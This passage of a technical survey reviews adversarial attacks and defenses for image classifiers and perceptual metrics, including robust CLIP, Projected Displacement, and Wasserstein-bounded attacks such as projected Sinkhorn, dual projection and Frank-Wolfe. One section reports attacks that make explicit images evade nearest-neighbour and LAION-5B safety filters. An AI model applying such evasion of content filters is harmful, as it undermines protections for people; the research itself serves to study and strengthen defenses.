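Adversarial training improved the encoders' agreement with human judgments. The CLIP encoders gained three to nine points on both NIGHTS and BAPPS before any tuning on human choices. DINO gained less than one point on NIGHTS and about three on BAPPS. As image classifiers, the robust CLIP models lost accuracy on unaltered images, as adversarially trained models usually do. Croce and colleagues suggest that the training suppresses fine patterns that carry no meaning for people.

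A model that agrees with people about which images are similar may not agree with them about how to categorize images. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four classifiers used to make the images matched individual answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority of other participants matched them at least 85% of the time.

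The figures near 50% are weak evidence against the classifiers. On each of these images, the two classifiers give different labels, so exactly one of them matches whichever of the two labels a person chooses. The average over the four classifiers must therefore be about 50%, however well they agree with people in general. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. They matched people's answers 67.3% of the time, while people matched each other 81.3% of the time. Robust training thus leaves a clear gap between classifiers and people, at least on images chosen to be difficult.

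In another test relevant to missed changes, Croce and colleagues altered a noisy gray image until its embedding matched that of a photograph. With ordinary CLIP, the result looked like noise, although its cosine similarity to the photograph averaged 0.99. Robust CLIP gave the same images a much lower similarity, 0.34 for the FARE version. When the search used robust CLIP instead, it recovered recognizable subjects, colors and even small text.

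This suggests that robust encoders miss far fewer changes than ordinary ones. But some of the recovered images were mirrored or slightly shifted copies of the original. People may not notice a small shift, but they would notice a flip, so a small budget under robust CLIP would still allow some visible changes. Robust CLIP would therefore be better suited to a threat model that preserves labels than to one limited to imperceptible changes.

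### Image retrieval

Companies use perceptual metrics to find copies of known images and to filter out explicit ones, which gives attackers a reason to target the metric. Croce and colleagues built a simple filter that classifies a new image as safe, explicit or in between by copying the label of its nearest neighbor among 1,500 labeled images. The attacker knew the encoder but not the labeled images, and changed each explicit image by up to 8/255 to make its embedding resemble those of 16 safe images. The table shows how many explicit images the filter still caught.

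| Metric | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91.6% | 4.2% |
| DreamSim | 95.6% | 5.4% |
| R-LPIPS | 62.6% | 35.2% |
| LipSim, gap 0.5 | 65.8% | 26.2% |
| Robust CLIP, FARE | 92.2% | 75.0% |

The versions tuned on NIGHTS were less accurate on unaltered images here. Tuning lowered the FARE version's accuracy on safe pictures from 88.6% to 78.4%, and Croce and colleagues interpret this drop as overfitting to the forced-choice task. Robust CLIP was also best at finding other photographs of a landmark after the query image was attacked, while CLIP and DreamSim failed almost completely.

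They also attacked the detector used to filter LAION-5B, a very large public dataset of captioned images. The attack cut its detection rate for explicit images from 99.6% to 28.2%. Flagging an image when either that detector or robust CLIP classified it as explicit raised the rate under attack to 91.0%. But the combined filter accepted only 9.3% of safe images altered to look explicit, so an attacker could still get harmless images removed.

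### Robust metrics as bounds for classifiers

As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a classifier trained or tested within a bound set by LipSim or by a robust CLIP or DINO encoder, although PPGD and LPA could use these distances. *R-LPIPS* proposes adversarial training with its own metric but leaves it to future work.

*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) is the closest later use. A counterfactual image shows what would have to change for a classifier to give a different answer. The paper measures distance with the activations of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and uses that distance to guide an image generator toward such images. The distance shapes the search path but doesn't define a budget for training or testing a classifier.

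Anyone who tries this would first have to choose a budget. The R-LPIPS comparison shows that copying one from another metric is misleading, and none of these papers measured how often people notice changes at a given distance.

### Projected Displacement

Muthukumar and colleagues avoid the weaknesses of neural metrics by using no neural network at all. Their threat model, Projected Displacement (PD), measures how far a change moves a picture toward examples with other labels. For a picture x, the method takes 50 training images from each of the other categories. The direction u from x to each of these images is an unsafe direction, because moving far enough along it changes the label. The threat of a change δ is

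$$d_{PD}(x,\delta) = \max_{u} \; \frac{\max(\langle \delta,u\rangle,\,0)}{\beta\,\|\tilde{x}-x\|_2}, \qquad \beta = \tfrac12$$

where x̃ is the training image that defines u, and ⟨δ, u⟩ is the length of the part of δ that points along u. If x̃ is at an L2 distance of 40, a change that moves 10 units toward it has a threat of 10/20 = 0.5. Moving all the way to x̃ gives a threat of 2, so a budget of 1 stops halfway. A change at right angles to every unsafe direction has a threat of zero, however large it is.

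The set of allowed changes is convex because each unsafe direction only adds a flat boundary, which makes projection much easier than under LPIPS or DreamSim. The threat also grows in proportion to the change, so an attacker can shrink a change until it is allowed. PD needs labeled training images, but no pretrained model or human judgments of similarity.

In their picture of a rose hip, changes of the same L-infinity size have threats of 0.38 for heavy saturation, 0.82 for noise, 1.30 for motion blur, and 3.16 for a change that turns the picture into another category. A budget of 1 therefore allows the noise and excludes the change of category, but it also excludes the harmless blur. In their test on common corruptions, PD separated most corruptions from changes of category about as well as DreamSim did, and it assigned low threat to some strong blur and noise where DreamSim did not.

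The test favors PD somewhat, because its label changes are differences between photographs of different categories, which is also how PD defines unsafe directions. The larger problem is that PD treats many other changes as harmless. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so each picture has 49,950 unsafe directions, while a 224 × 224 color image has 150,528 values. That leaves at least 100,000 independent directions at right angles to all the unsafe ones. An attacker could add noise there, up to the limits of the pixel range, without increasing the PD, and some of that noise would be highly visible.

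Muthukumar and colleagues tested six robust ImageNet classifiers on changes that satisfied both a PD limit and an L-infinity limit of 16/255, four times the usual limit for ImageNet. They did not test classifiers under PD alone. The best classifier's accuracy was 25% under the L-infinity limit alone and 32% with the PD limit added. Another classifier's accuracy rose from 4% to 17%, which moved it closer to classifiers that had ranked above it.

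They also tried two variants of PD. One counts only the part of a change that falls on the main object. The other treats a change toward a closely related category, such as another breed of dog, as more of a threat than an equal change toward a distant one. Both gave nearly the same accuracies as plain PD.

The higher accuracies may not mean that PD removes only unfair attacks. The test ran AutoAttack under the L-infinity limit and then projected the results onto the PD set, which could weaken attacks that would have stayed strong if the search had respected both limits. Muthukumar and colleagues acknowledge that attacks adapted to their threat model would often lower the measured accuracy.

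## Finding adversarial images within a Wasserstein bound

An attack under a Wasserstein bound can work like PGD, but projecting back to the nearest allowed image is much harder. The first fast method for this projection, from 2019, often stopped so far short of the bound that weak classifiers looked robust. Two groups published stronger attacks in 2020, and one of them fooled the same CIFAR-10 network about as often with a bound one twentieth as large.

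### Projection as an optimization problem

Let x be the original image and w the image after a gradient step. The projection looks for the allowed image z that is closest to w:

$$\min_{z,\;\Pi\ge 0}\; \tfrac12\|w-z\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j \Pi_{ij}=x_i,\quad \sum_i \Pi_{ij}=z_j,\quad \sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}\le\epsilon$$

Measuring the Wasserstein distance between two given images already requires finding an optimal transport plan. The projection has to find the new image and a plan for reaching it at the same time.

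If an image has two neighboring pixels, x = (0.6, 0.4), the target is w = (0.2, 0.8) and the budget is 0.1, then only 0.1 of the intensity can move to the second pixel, so the projection is (0.5, 0.5). This is easy to compute because there is only one useful move. A handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so its transport plan has 614,656 entries, and the attack has to compute a new projection after every gradient step. Wong and colleagues judged a general-purpose solver too slow for this and solved a slightly different problem.

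### Projected Sinkhorn

They added an entropy term to the quantity that the projection minimizes:

$$\tfrac12\|w-z\|_2^2 + \frac1\lambda \sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}\log\Pi_{ij}$$

The sum is lowest when the plan spreads intensity evenly over many destinations. A larger λ gives this term less weight and brings the problem closer to the original one. Marco Cuturi used the same term in 2013 to compute Wasserstein distances quickly with Sinkhorn iteration, which alternately rescales the rows and columns of a matrix.

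With the entropy term, every entry of the best plan has the form

$$\Pi_{ij} = e^{\alpha_i}\; e^{-\psi C_{ij}-1}\; e^{\beta_j}$$

For a digit, the algorithm now has to find 784 values of α, 784 values of β and a single ψ, instead of 614,656 plan entries. The values of α, β and ψ are the problem's dual variables, one for each constraint. The variable ψ penalizes movement. With ψ at 3, a one-pixel move starts with about 5% of the weight of staying put, and a two-pixel move with about 0.25%.

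The algorithm updates the three sets of variables in turn until they stop changing:

$$\begin{aligned}
\alpha_i &\leftarrow \log x_i - \log \sum_j e^{-\psi C_{ij}-1}\,e^{\beta_j}\\
\beta_j &\leftarrow \lambda w_j - \mathcal{L}\Big(\lambda e^{\lambda w_j}\sum_i e^{\alpha_i}\, e^{-\psi C_{ij}-1}\Big)\\
\psi &\leftarrow \psi + t\;\frac{\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}-\epsilon}{\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}^2}
\end{aligned}$$

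The α update rescales each row of the plan so that it adds up to the original pixel's value. The β update does the same for the columns, but their targets are the pixels of the new image, which the algorithm is still computing. The β update therefore uses the Lambert function ℒ, the inverse of y·eʸ, which a computer evaluates numerically.

The ψ update has no exact formula, so the algorithm estimates the best value with a Newton step. If the plan's transport cost is 0.15 and the budget is 0.1, the step's numerator is the excess, 0.05. If all the movement is between adjacent pixels at a transport cost of 1, the denominator is 0.15, so ψ rises by 0.33, which penalizes movement more heavily. The step size t starts at 1, and the algorithm halves it whenever the step would make ψ negative.

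At the end, the projected image is

$$z_j = w_j - \beta_j/\lambda$$

so each β measures how far the projection falls short of the target at that pixel.

Each round of updates takes time proportional to the square of the number of pixels with a full transport plan, but only to the number of pixels when transport is limited to 5 × 5 windows. On CIFAR-10, a projection typically took 30 to 40 rounds, at about 0.02 seconds per round for a batch of 100 images. At that rate, the projections in a 400-step attack take four to five minutes per batch.

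Wong and colleagues point out that the transport plan still has to meet the budget when the entropy term is added, so the projected image is inside the allowed set. The only error is that it may not be the allowed image closest to w.

### Results on ordinary classifiers

Wong and colleagues started the attack on each image with a small radius and raised the radius every ten steps until the classifier erred or the attack ran out of steps. On CIFAR-10, a standard ResNet-18 classified 94.7% of unaltered images correctly. Attacks with a radius of 0.01 fooled it on 25% of the images, and a radius of 0.1 reduced its accuracy to 3%.

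The attack needed larger radii on MNIST digits than on CIFAR-10 photographs. It fooled an ordinary MNIST classifier on half the images at a radius of 0.5 and on 94% at a radius of 1. Converting each digit to pure black and white before classifying it, which people often consider an easy defense for MNIST, helped only slightly. Part of the difference comes from the units, since the same radius corresponds to moving about 15 times as much intensity in a typical CIFAR-10 photograph as in a digit.

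### Why projected Sinkhorn leaves budget unused

Wu and colleagues tested the projection on two random 400-pixel images at a Wasserstein distance of 0.797 from each other. They projected one image onto the allowed set around the other, with budgets of 0.5 and 1. With a budget of 1, the image is already inside the set, so a correct projection returns it unchanged. The table gives the distance of each result from the center image, with the number of rounds in parentheses.

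| Budget | Correct distance | Heavy smoothing | Medium smoothing | Light smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.267 (28) | 0.402 (44) | 0.437 (205) |
| 1.0 | 0.797 | 0.356 (21) | 0.498 (111) | 0.555 (197) |

Even with light smoothing, projected Sinkhorn moved an image that should not have moved, leaving it about 30% closer to the center. Lighter smoothing caused numerical errors. Two newer algorithms by Wu and colleagues gave the correct distance to three decimal places in both cases.

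The entropy term can use up the budget without changing the image. Suppose an image has two pixels that both hold 0.5, the target w is the original image, and the budget is 0.1. Nothing needs to move, but the entropy term is lower for a plan that spreads intensity, so the best plan sends 0.05 from each pixel to the other. These moves cancel and leave the image the same, but they use the whole budget. If w is a different image, swaps like these still use part of the budget and leave less for real changes.

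The problem is worse for larger images. Wu and colleagues explain that when w is close to x, the squared-distance term is almost zero, while the entropy term can be as large as (log n)/λ for an image of n pixels. The entropy term then dominates unless λ is very large, but a very large λ slows the algorithm and eventually causes numerical overflow.

The error also accumulates over an attack. PGD normally takes many small steps, most of which stay inside the allowed set. Projected Sinkhorn pulls the image back toward the original after each step, so an attack with small steps hardly lowers a classifier's accuracy. Large steps work better because they move w far from x, where the squared-distance term matters more, but they also make the search erratic.

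Hu and colleagues independently found that the attack often used less than half its budget. Wu and colleagues measured an average distance of only 0.11 on 100 MNIST digits with a budget of 0.5. Accuracy measured with this attack at a budget of 0.5 therefore reflects a classifier's performance at much smaller distances. It is still an upper bound on robust accuracy at that budget, but a loose one.

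### Keeping pixels in range

Moving intensity can also push a pixel above 1, the value of pure white. Lp attacks clamp such pixels to 1, and Wong and colleagues did the same, but clamping is unsafe under a Wasserstein bound. If a pixel at 0.9 receives 0.3 from a neighbor, clamping it to 1 discards 0.2 of the intensity. Rescaling the image so that its intensities again sum to 1 then in effect spreads the missing 0.2 over the whole picture, which can add far more Wasserstein distance than the original move.

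Clamping rarely pushed Projected Sinkhorn's images over the budget because the attack used so little of it. When Hu and colleagues made the attack stronger, clamping left the images over budget by 50% on average, and by more than 200% in some cases.

Their constrained Sinkhorn method builds the pixel range into the projection by adding the condition z_j ≤ r, where r is the value of a white pixel after scaling. This adds a fourth dual variable for each pixel:

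$$\phi_j \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda(w_j-r)-\beta_j\big) \qquad\qquad z_j = w_j - (\beta_j+\phi_j)/\lambda$$

The value of φ is zero for a pixel below white. For a pixel that would end up above white, φ is just large enough to bring it down to r, and the plan sends the remaining intensity elsewhere. The algorithm stops only when the cost is within 1% of the budget and the total intensity is within 1% of the original.

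The extra condition more than doubles the running time. Hu and colleagues recovered most of the added time by starting each projection from the dual variables of the previous attack step, since consecutive projections are similar problems. The table shows the time to attack the whole MNIST test set on one graphics processor and the average radius needed to fool an ordinary classifier.

| Attack | Time | Average radius |
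|---|---|---|
| Projected Sinkhorn | 34 minutes | 0.443 |
| Constrained Sinkhorn | 78 minutes | 0.460 |
| Constrained Sinkhorn, reusing dual variables | 38 minutes | 0.460 |
| The same, with larger L2 steps | 38 minutes | 0.135 |

Enforcing the pixel range makes the attack slightly weaker because it removes invalid images. Nearly all the gain in strength comes from the gradient step.

Wong and colleagues used the sign of the gradient, so every pixel changed by the same amount before projection. Hu and colleagues used steps proportional to the gradient, so the pixels that most affect the classifier changed most. Their steps were also much larger, up to 6% of the image's total intensity at a single pixel. A small Wasserstein bound allows little movement of intensity, so changing every pixel equally probably wastes most of that movement.

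Both changes strengthen the attack. On a CIFAR-10 network that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist their attack, larger steps alone lowered accuracy from 82% to 55% at one radius, and adding L2 steps lowered it to 20%. However, constrained Sinkhorn keeps the entropy term, and numerical problems return with steps above 8% of the total intensity.

### Optimizing the transport plan directly

Wu and colleagues changed what the attack searches for. Their attack adjusts the transport plan instead of the image:

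$$\max_{\Pi\ge0}\; L\big(f(z),y\big) \quad \text{with} \quad z_j=\sum_i\Pi_{ij}, \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j\Pi_{ij}=x_i,\quad \sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}\le\epsilon\sum_i x_i$$

Summing each column of the plan gives the attacked image, so the columns no longer have to be constrained to match an unknown image. That leaves one condition on each row and one on the total transport cost. Sending a little more intensity to pixel j changes the loss by the same amount wherever the intensity comes from, so every row of the plan has the same gradient, which is the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the image. Wu and colleagues developed two ways to search the set of plans that meet these conditions.

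#### Dual projection

The first is PGD on the plan. After a gradient step turns the plan into a table G, the projection finds the nearest table that meets the constraints. Wu and colleagues tried alternating between the row conditions and the cost condition, a standard technique called Dykstra's algorithm, but it converged slowly. They instead put a price ψ on movement, which here is the only dual variable:

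$$\Pi(\psi)=\arg\min_{\Pi\ge0,\;\sum_j\Pi_{ij}=x_i}\;\|\Pi-(G-\psi C)\|^2$$

For a fixed penalty on transport cost, each row is a separate problem that a known algorithm solves exactly by sorting the row's entries. Suppose a pixel has intensity 0.6, which it can keep or send one or two pixels away, and the gradient step has set its row to (0.5, 0.4, 0.3). With no penalty, the nearest valid row is (0.3, 0.2, 0.1), which has a transport cost of 0.4. A penalty of 0.2 gives (0.45, 0.15, 0), with a cost of 0.15, and a penalty of 0.4 gives (0.55, 0.05, 0), with a cost of 0.05.

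Raising the multiplier on transport cost never increases the plan's total transport cost, so the algorithm can find the right multiplier by bisection. It tries the midpoint of the possible range, raises the multiplier if the plan exceeds the Wasserstein bound, lowers it otherwise, and repeats. About 15 halvings narrow the range to within 0.0001. The algorithm then uses the upper end of that range, so the plan never exceeds the bound. The projection has no entropy term and is exact apart from the small error left by bisection.

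#### Frank-Wolfe steps

The Frank-Wolfe method, which dates from 1956, avoids projection. At each step it treats the loss as linear, finds the allowed plan that would be best if this were true, and blends the current plan with it:

$$\Pi^{(t+1)}=(1-\eta_t)\,\Pi^{(t)}+\eta_t\,\hat\Pi, \qquad \eta_t=\frac{2}{t+1}$$

The allowed set is convex, so a blend of two allowed plans is also allowed. The remaining step is to find the best plan Π̂ for a linear loss, which Wu and colleagues call the linear minimization step. Let H be the negative of the gradient, so that lower values are better for the attacker. For a given multiplier ψ, each pixel sends all of its intensity to the destination with the lowest H_ij + ψC_ij, and the algorithm again searches for the ψ at which the whole plan meets the budget.

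This can fail when two destinations tie. Suppose a pixel has an intensity of 1 and a black neighbor, and the budget is 0.5. H is 1 for staying and −1 for moving. The best allowed plan moves exactly half the intensity. The correct multiplier on transport distance is 2, but it gives both options a value of 1, so every split is equally good. A rounding error could then send all the intensity to the neighbor, which would use twice the budget.

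Wu and colleagues break such ties with a small entropy term of weight γ, which gives

$$\hat\Pi_{ij}=x_i\,\frac{e^{-(H_{ij}+\psi C_{ij})/\gamma}}{\sum_k e^{-(H_{ik}+\psi C_{ik})/\gamma}}$$

In the example, the pixel now splits its intensity equally at a price of 2, as it should. The term causes less trouble here than in projected Sinkhorn, where it can outweigh a squared distance that is almost zero. Wu and colleagues scale the gradient so that its largest entry is 1, and a γ of 0.001 is small by comparison.

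### Speed and strength compared

With a 5 × 5 square, each round of projected Sinkhorn or of the linear minimization step takes time proportional to 25 times the number of pixels. Dual projection also sorts each row, which adds a small factor. In practice, both new methods are faster than projected Sinkhorn. A round of dual projection took a fifth to a seventh as long as a round of projected Sinkhorn on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and about half as long on ImageNet. A round of the linear minimization step was two to three times faster than a round of dual projection. Part of the difference comes from the Lambert function, which takes up roughly 30% of projected Sinkhorn's running time. Dual projection's advantage on ImageNet disappeared on a different graphics processor.

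The attacks differ much more in strength. Wu and colleagues ran them on the same CIFAR-10 network that Wong and colleagues had attacked, with these results:

| Attack | Rounds per projection | Accuracy at radius 0.001 | At 0.003 | At 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected Sinkhorn, original λ of 3,000 | 33 | 93.0% | 89.5% | 85.7% |
| Projected Sinkhorn, λ of 10,000 | 79 | 89.9% | 78.3% | 65.6% |
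| PGD with dual projection | 15 | 30.3% | 5.6% | 3.4% |
| Frank-Wolfe | 15 | 33.5% | 7.2% | 3.7% |

With its original setting, projected Sinkhorn fooled the network on fewer than one in ten of the images it otherwise classified correctly. Dual projection fooled it on nearly all of them at the same radius. Projected Sinkhorn also had an advantage in this comparison, because Wu and colleagues let its images exceed the valid pixel range but kept those from their own attacks within it.

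A separate projection at the end of the attack corrects the pixel range, because running it after every step would be too slow. Without this correction, accuracy at radius 0.005 was 0.2% for dual projection. The correction matters most for digits, whose strokes are already white. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, it raised accuracy from 42.6% to 63.4%. An attack that kept pixels in range throughout, as constrained Sinkhorn does, might find better adversarial images, so the corrected figures could still overstate robustness.

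Wu and colleagues also attacked ImageNet photographs, which no one had done under this bound. Their attack cut a ResNet-50's accuracy on 100 photographs from 72% to 9% at a radius of 0.001 and to 7% at 0.005. The best version of projected Sinkhorn cut it only to 61% and 38% at the same radii. Each percentage point is one photograph, but the gaps between the attacks are 52 and 31 points.

Neither group tested the other's attack, but their MNIST results allow a rough comparison. Interpolating between the accuracies that Wu and colleagues report at radii from 0.1 to 0.5 suggests that dual projection needs an average radius of about 0.13 to fool the classifier. Hu and colleagues report 0.135 for their attack. For projected Sinkhorn, the same calculation gives roughly the average that Hu and colleagues measured, so the two classifiers are probably similar. The two attacks therefore seem to be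 about equally strong on digits, although only one keeps the entropy term in its projection.

### Whether the changes follow the shapes in an image

Wong and colleagues noticed that the changes made by their Wasserstein attack followed the outlines of objects, while L-infinity attacks also altered the background. They took this as a sign that the Wasserstein distance captures the structure of images. Wu and colleagues argue instead that heavy entropy smoothing produces the outlines.

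If each pixel in a row with values 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 gives a tenth of its intensity to each of its neighbors, only the two pixels at the edge between bright and dark change. The last bright pixel drops to 0.9 and the first dark one rises to 0.1, while every other pixel receives as much as it gives. A picture of the change therefore looks like an outline. The entropy term encourages this kind of even spreading, whatever the classifier responds to.

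The experiments support this explanation. With γ at 0.001, both attacks by Wu and colleagues changed only a few scattered pixels, with no visible outline. Raising γ to 10 in the Frank-Wolfe attack, with everything else unchanged, made the outlines appear. Wong and colleagues had found a related effect when they lowered λ, which also strengthens the smoothing. The images blurred, and at the lowest values the blur was so severe that the attack found no adversarial images.

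The changes depend partly on the image under any search method, because added intensity has to come from nearby pixels, but this limits only where changes can occur. Strong attacks concentrate the change in a few pixels, so the appearance of the early examples is not good evidence that the bound matches human vision.

### Attacks since 2021

Later work has made the search need less computation, applied it to other kinds of data, or replaced the distance. *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* (Wegel, Assion and colleagues, 2021) reduces the computation by using flows, an idea from Levine and Feizi. A flow records only how much intensity passes between adjacent pixels. For example, moving 0.05 of the intensity two pixels to the right counts as 0.05 across each of two borders, for a total of 0.1. If intensity moves only horizontally and vertically, any transport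 plan can be broken into such steps, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest total flow that turns one image into the other.

For a 28 × 28 digit, a flow between adjacent pixels has 1,512 values, one per border, compared with 614,656 entries in a full transport plan. The Wasserstein bound becomes an L1 bound on the flow, plus the condition that no pixel becomes negative. PGD on the flow then needs only a projection with linear constraints, which standard software can solve. Opposite flows across the same border cancel, so the attack can't use up its budget by swapping mass between adjacent pixels.

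In first experiments, this attack was about 160 times faster than projected Sinkhorn, but its changes were about 1.2 times as large. That is a weak result because projected Sinkhorn needs far larger changes than the attacks of 2020. Wegel and colleagues say they had not yet evaluated the attack thoroughly. Their conditions also leave out the upper limit on pixel values, so some of the images may be invalid.

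*Internal Wasserstein Distance for Adversarial Attack and Defense* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2021) replaces the pixel-based distance with one that compares the patches in two images, regardless of where each patch sits. Swapping the left and right halves of a picture gives a distance of zero, while the pixel-based distance would be large if the halves differ. The attack trains an image generator to fool the classifier, while a second network checks whether the generated patches resemble the original's. For a photograph of a volcano, the generator produced scenes with one or more volcanoes of different sizes in different places.

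This attack fooled two ordinary ImageNet classifiers on every image, while the Frank-Wolfe attack by Wu and colleagues fooled one on 98% of images and the other on 100%. But the first attack has no fixed budget, and it changed the pixels more than any of the other attacks in both L2 and L-infinity distance. People would easily notice a second volcano, so the attack belongs to the unrestricted threat model.

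#### Heart recordings

A signal that varies only over time is like a single row of pixels, so an attacker can try the same running-total formula for the Wasserstein distance. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (Wang, Xiong and Lou, 2023) uses this formula to attack classifiers of electrocardiograms (ECGs). The formula gives a true transport cost only when both signals are nonnegative and have equal totals. A raw ECG dips below zero, so it would need rescaling first.

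Their projection runs gradient descent on the Wasserstein distance until the signal is within the budget. Like projected Sinkhorn, it ends at an allowed signal but not necessarily the nearest one. To constrain the search, they first clip the signal to an L-infinity bound and start the Wasserstein projection from there, which usually worked better than projecting directly. The attack's success rate depended on the two budgets and reached 100%, 62% and 74% on three ECG datasets. Loosening either bound helped at first and then often lowered the success rate. A looser bound allows every signal that a tighter one does, so the search must have been failing.

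Wang, Xiong and Lou also report that their attack usually succeeds more often than L-infinity PGD at the same scale. They set the L-infinity budget to the largest single change in any of their Wasserstein examples. All of those examples therefore lie inside the L-infinity bound, and a thorough L-infinity attack would succeed at least as often. The result reflects how well each search worked more than it reflects the two distances. They judged which changes looked more natural by comparing a few plotted signals, and did not study how viewers such as physicians see them.

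#### Attacks on whole datasets

More recent "Wasserstein attacks" mostly change a dataset instead of moving intensity within an image. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023) introduced one called W-PGD, which has a much simpler projection. It takes a gradient step on every image, computes the average size d of the changes, and multiplies all of them by δ/d, where δ is the budget. For example, if the changes to two images have L2 lengths of 1 and 3, their root-mean-square average is 2.24, and a budget of 0.5 reduces the lengths to 0.22 and 0.67. In principle the algorithm should also work out which attacked image to pair with which original, but that takes a lot of computation, so the experiments pair each image with its own altered version.

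W-PGD gives all of an image's weight to one attacked version. In their 2025 attack, Le and colleagues collect several candidates for each image, add more by bisection, and then solve a single transport problem over the whole dataset to set each candidate's weight. This step resembles the plan-based attacks on single images, except that the plan has an entry for each candidate image instead of each pair of pixels.

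*Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (2026) looks for the smallest change to a dataset that moves some average property to a chosen value. If the property is the average brightness of the images, the solution adds the same constant to every pixel of every image. Raising the average from 0.45 to 0.50 adds 0.05 to each pixel, or almost 13 levels on the 0–255 scale. The pixel-level Wasserstein bound excludes this change at any budget because it alters the total intensity.

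No pixel-level attack from 2025 or 2026 appears to have replaced the methods of 2020. A test of an image classifier under this bound would still start with constrained Sinkhorn, dual projection or Frank-Wolfe. It should probably include more than one of them, since the Wasserstein distance seems to have no standard combination of attacks like AutoAttack.

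## Defenses against Wasserstein-bounded attacks

The protection from adversarial training depends on the strength of the attack used in training, and the first Wasserstein attack was weak. Certificates do not depend on an attack, but so far they cover only very small radii.

### Adversarial training and its re-evaluation

Wong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images from their projected Sinkhorn attack. At a radius of 0.1, this network kept 76% accuracy under the attack, compared with 3% for the ordinary network. It classified 80.7% of unaltered images correctly. A network with certified training against L-infinity changes also seemed robust, with accuracy falling only from 66% to 61%.

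Hu and colleagues later attacked the Wasserstein-trained CIFAR-10 network with constrained Sinkhorn and larger L2 steps. The radii use the scale printed in their paper, which includes the pixel count.

| Radius | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under projected Sinkhorn | 82% | 82% | 82% | 82% | 81% | 80% |
| Accuracy under the stronger attack | 68% | 58% | 35% | 20% | 9% | 1% |

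The old attack hardly affected the network even at a radius of 500, where the new one fooled it on almost every image.

Results from Wu and colleagues suggest that the pixel count in this scale is 3,072, not 1,024. Their dual projection attack on what appears to be the same network left 72.5% accuracy at a radius of 0.001, 64.4% at 0.002 and 42.2% at 0.005. With a count of 3,072, these radii become about 9, 18 and 46, where the attack by Hu and colleagues leaves similar accuracies. With 1,024, they would be 3, 6 and 15, and the two attacks would differ by up to 20 points. If 3,072 is right, the radius of 0.1 at which Wong and colleagues measured 76% accuracy is about 920, where the stronger attack leaves at most 1%.

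#### Training on stronger attacks

Wu and colleagues trained new networks on Frank-Wolfe attacks, which need less computation than dual projection. They used a radius of 0.005 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST digits. The table compares these networks with ordinary ones and with the networks that Wong and colleagues released. Where projected Sinkhorn ran at more than one smoothing setting, the table lists the lowest accuracy.

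| Images and radius | Trained on | Unaltered | Projected Sinkhorn | Frank-Wolfe | Dual projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.005 | Unaltered images | 94.7% | 65.6% | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.005 | Projected Sinkhorn | 81.7% | 81.0% | 41.2% | 42.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.005 | Frank-Wolfe | 82.6% | 80.1% | 62.6% | 56.8% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Unaltered images | – | 95.2% | 67.5% | 63.4% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Projected Sinkhorn | 97.3% | 93.8% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
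| MNIST, 0.1 | Frank-Wolfe | 95.8% | 94.5% | 92.5% | 92.6% |
| MNIST, 0.5 | Projected Sinkhorn | 97.3% | 86.5% | 39.6% | 0.6% |
| MNIST, 0.5 | Frank-Wolfe | 95.8% | 86.8% | 66.8% | 59.7% |

Under the strongest attack on each network, Frank-Wolfe training raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 41.2% to 56.8% without lowering accuracy on unaltered images. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Wong and colleagues trained their network at radii from 0.01 to 0.38, far above the test radius of 0.005. But projected Sinkhorn leaves much of its budget unused, so the training images changed less than those radii suggest.

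The results on the digits are more alarming. At a radius of 0.1, dual projection reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 63.4% and that of the network trained on projected Sinkhorn to 1.1%, so training against the weaker attack was worse than no defense. Wu and colleagues think the network overfitted to the attack used in training. One possible reason is that the entropy term in projected Sinkhorn spreads intensity smoothly among neighboring pixels, and a network can learn to ignore this without learning to withstand a few large, concentrated moves.

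Some of the Frank-Wolfe figures are also unreliable. For the digit network trained on projected Sinkhorn, accuracy under Frank-Wolfe rises from 4.8% at a radius of 0.1 to 39.6% at 0.5. A larger budget can't help the defender, so the attack must have failed. Wu and colleagues trace the failure to the correction that brings pixel values back into range after the search. Without that correction, accuracy falls steadily to zero.

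#### A plateau at 43%

Hu and colleagues trained networks against constrained Sinkhorn, letting each projection miss the budget by up to 10% to save time. Their CIFAR-10 network had 84.4% accuracy on unaltered images. Under their attack, its accuracy was 52% at a printed radius of 100 and 43% at 200, compared with 20% and 9% for the older network.

They also report 43% at 400, 800 and 1,600. At 1,600 an attacker can move roughly a sixth of a photograph's intensity by one pixel, so the network is unlikely to be as robust there as at 200. The same attack brought the older network to zero at 1,000. The search probably gets stuck on the new network, which would make 43% a loose upper bound, possibly at smaller radii too. Hu and colleagues varied the step size, which changed the result by a point or two, but didn't try another kind of attack.

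The accuracy of their digit network falls more normally, from 81% at a radius of 100 to 14% at 800 and 1% at 1,600. But there is reason to doubt the digit figures too. Against the digit network from Wong and colleagues, the attack by Hu and colleagues leaves 68% accuracy at a radius of 50 and 39% at 100 (0.06 and 0.13 on the scale of Wu and colleagues). Dual projection leaves 1.1% at 0.1 on that scale. The two attacks are about equally strong on ordinary digit classifiers, so the difference seems to appear only on adversarially trained ones, assuming both groups attacked the same released network. Neither group tested the other's defense.

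Larger training radii cause trouble as well. When Wu and colleagues tried 0.4 and 0.5 on digits, training collapsed.

### Shifts, rotations and blurs

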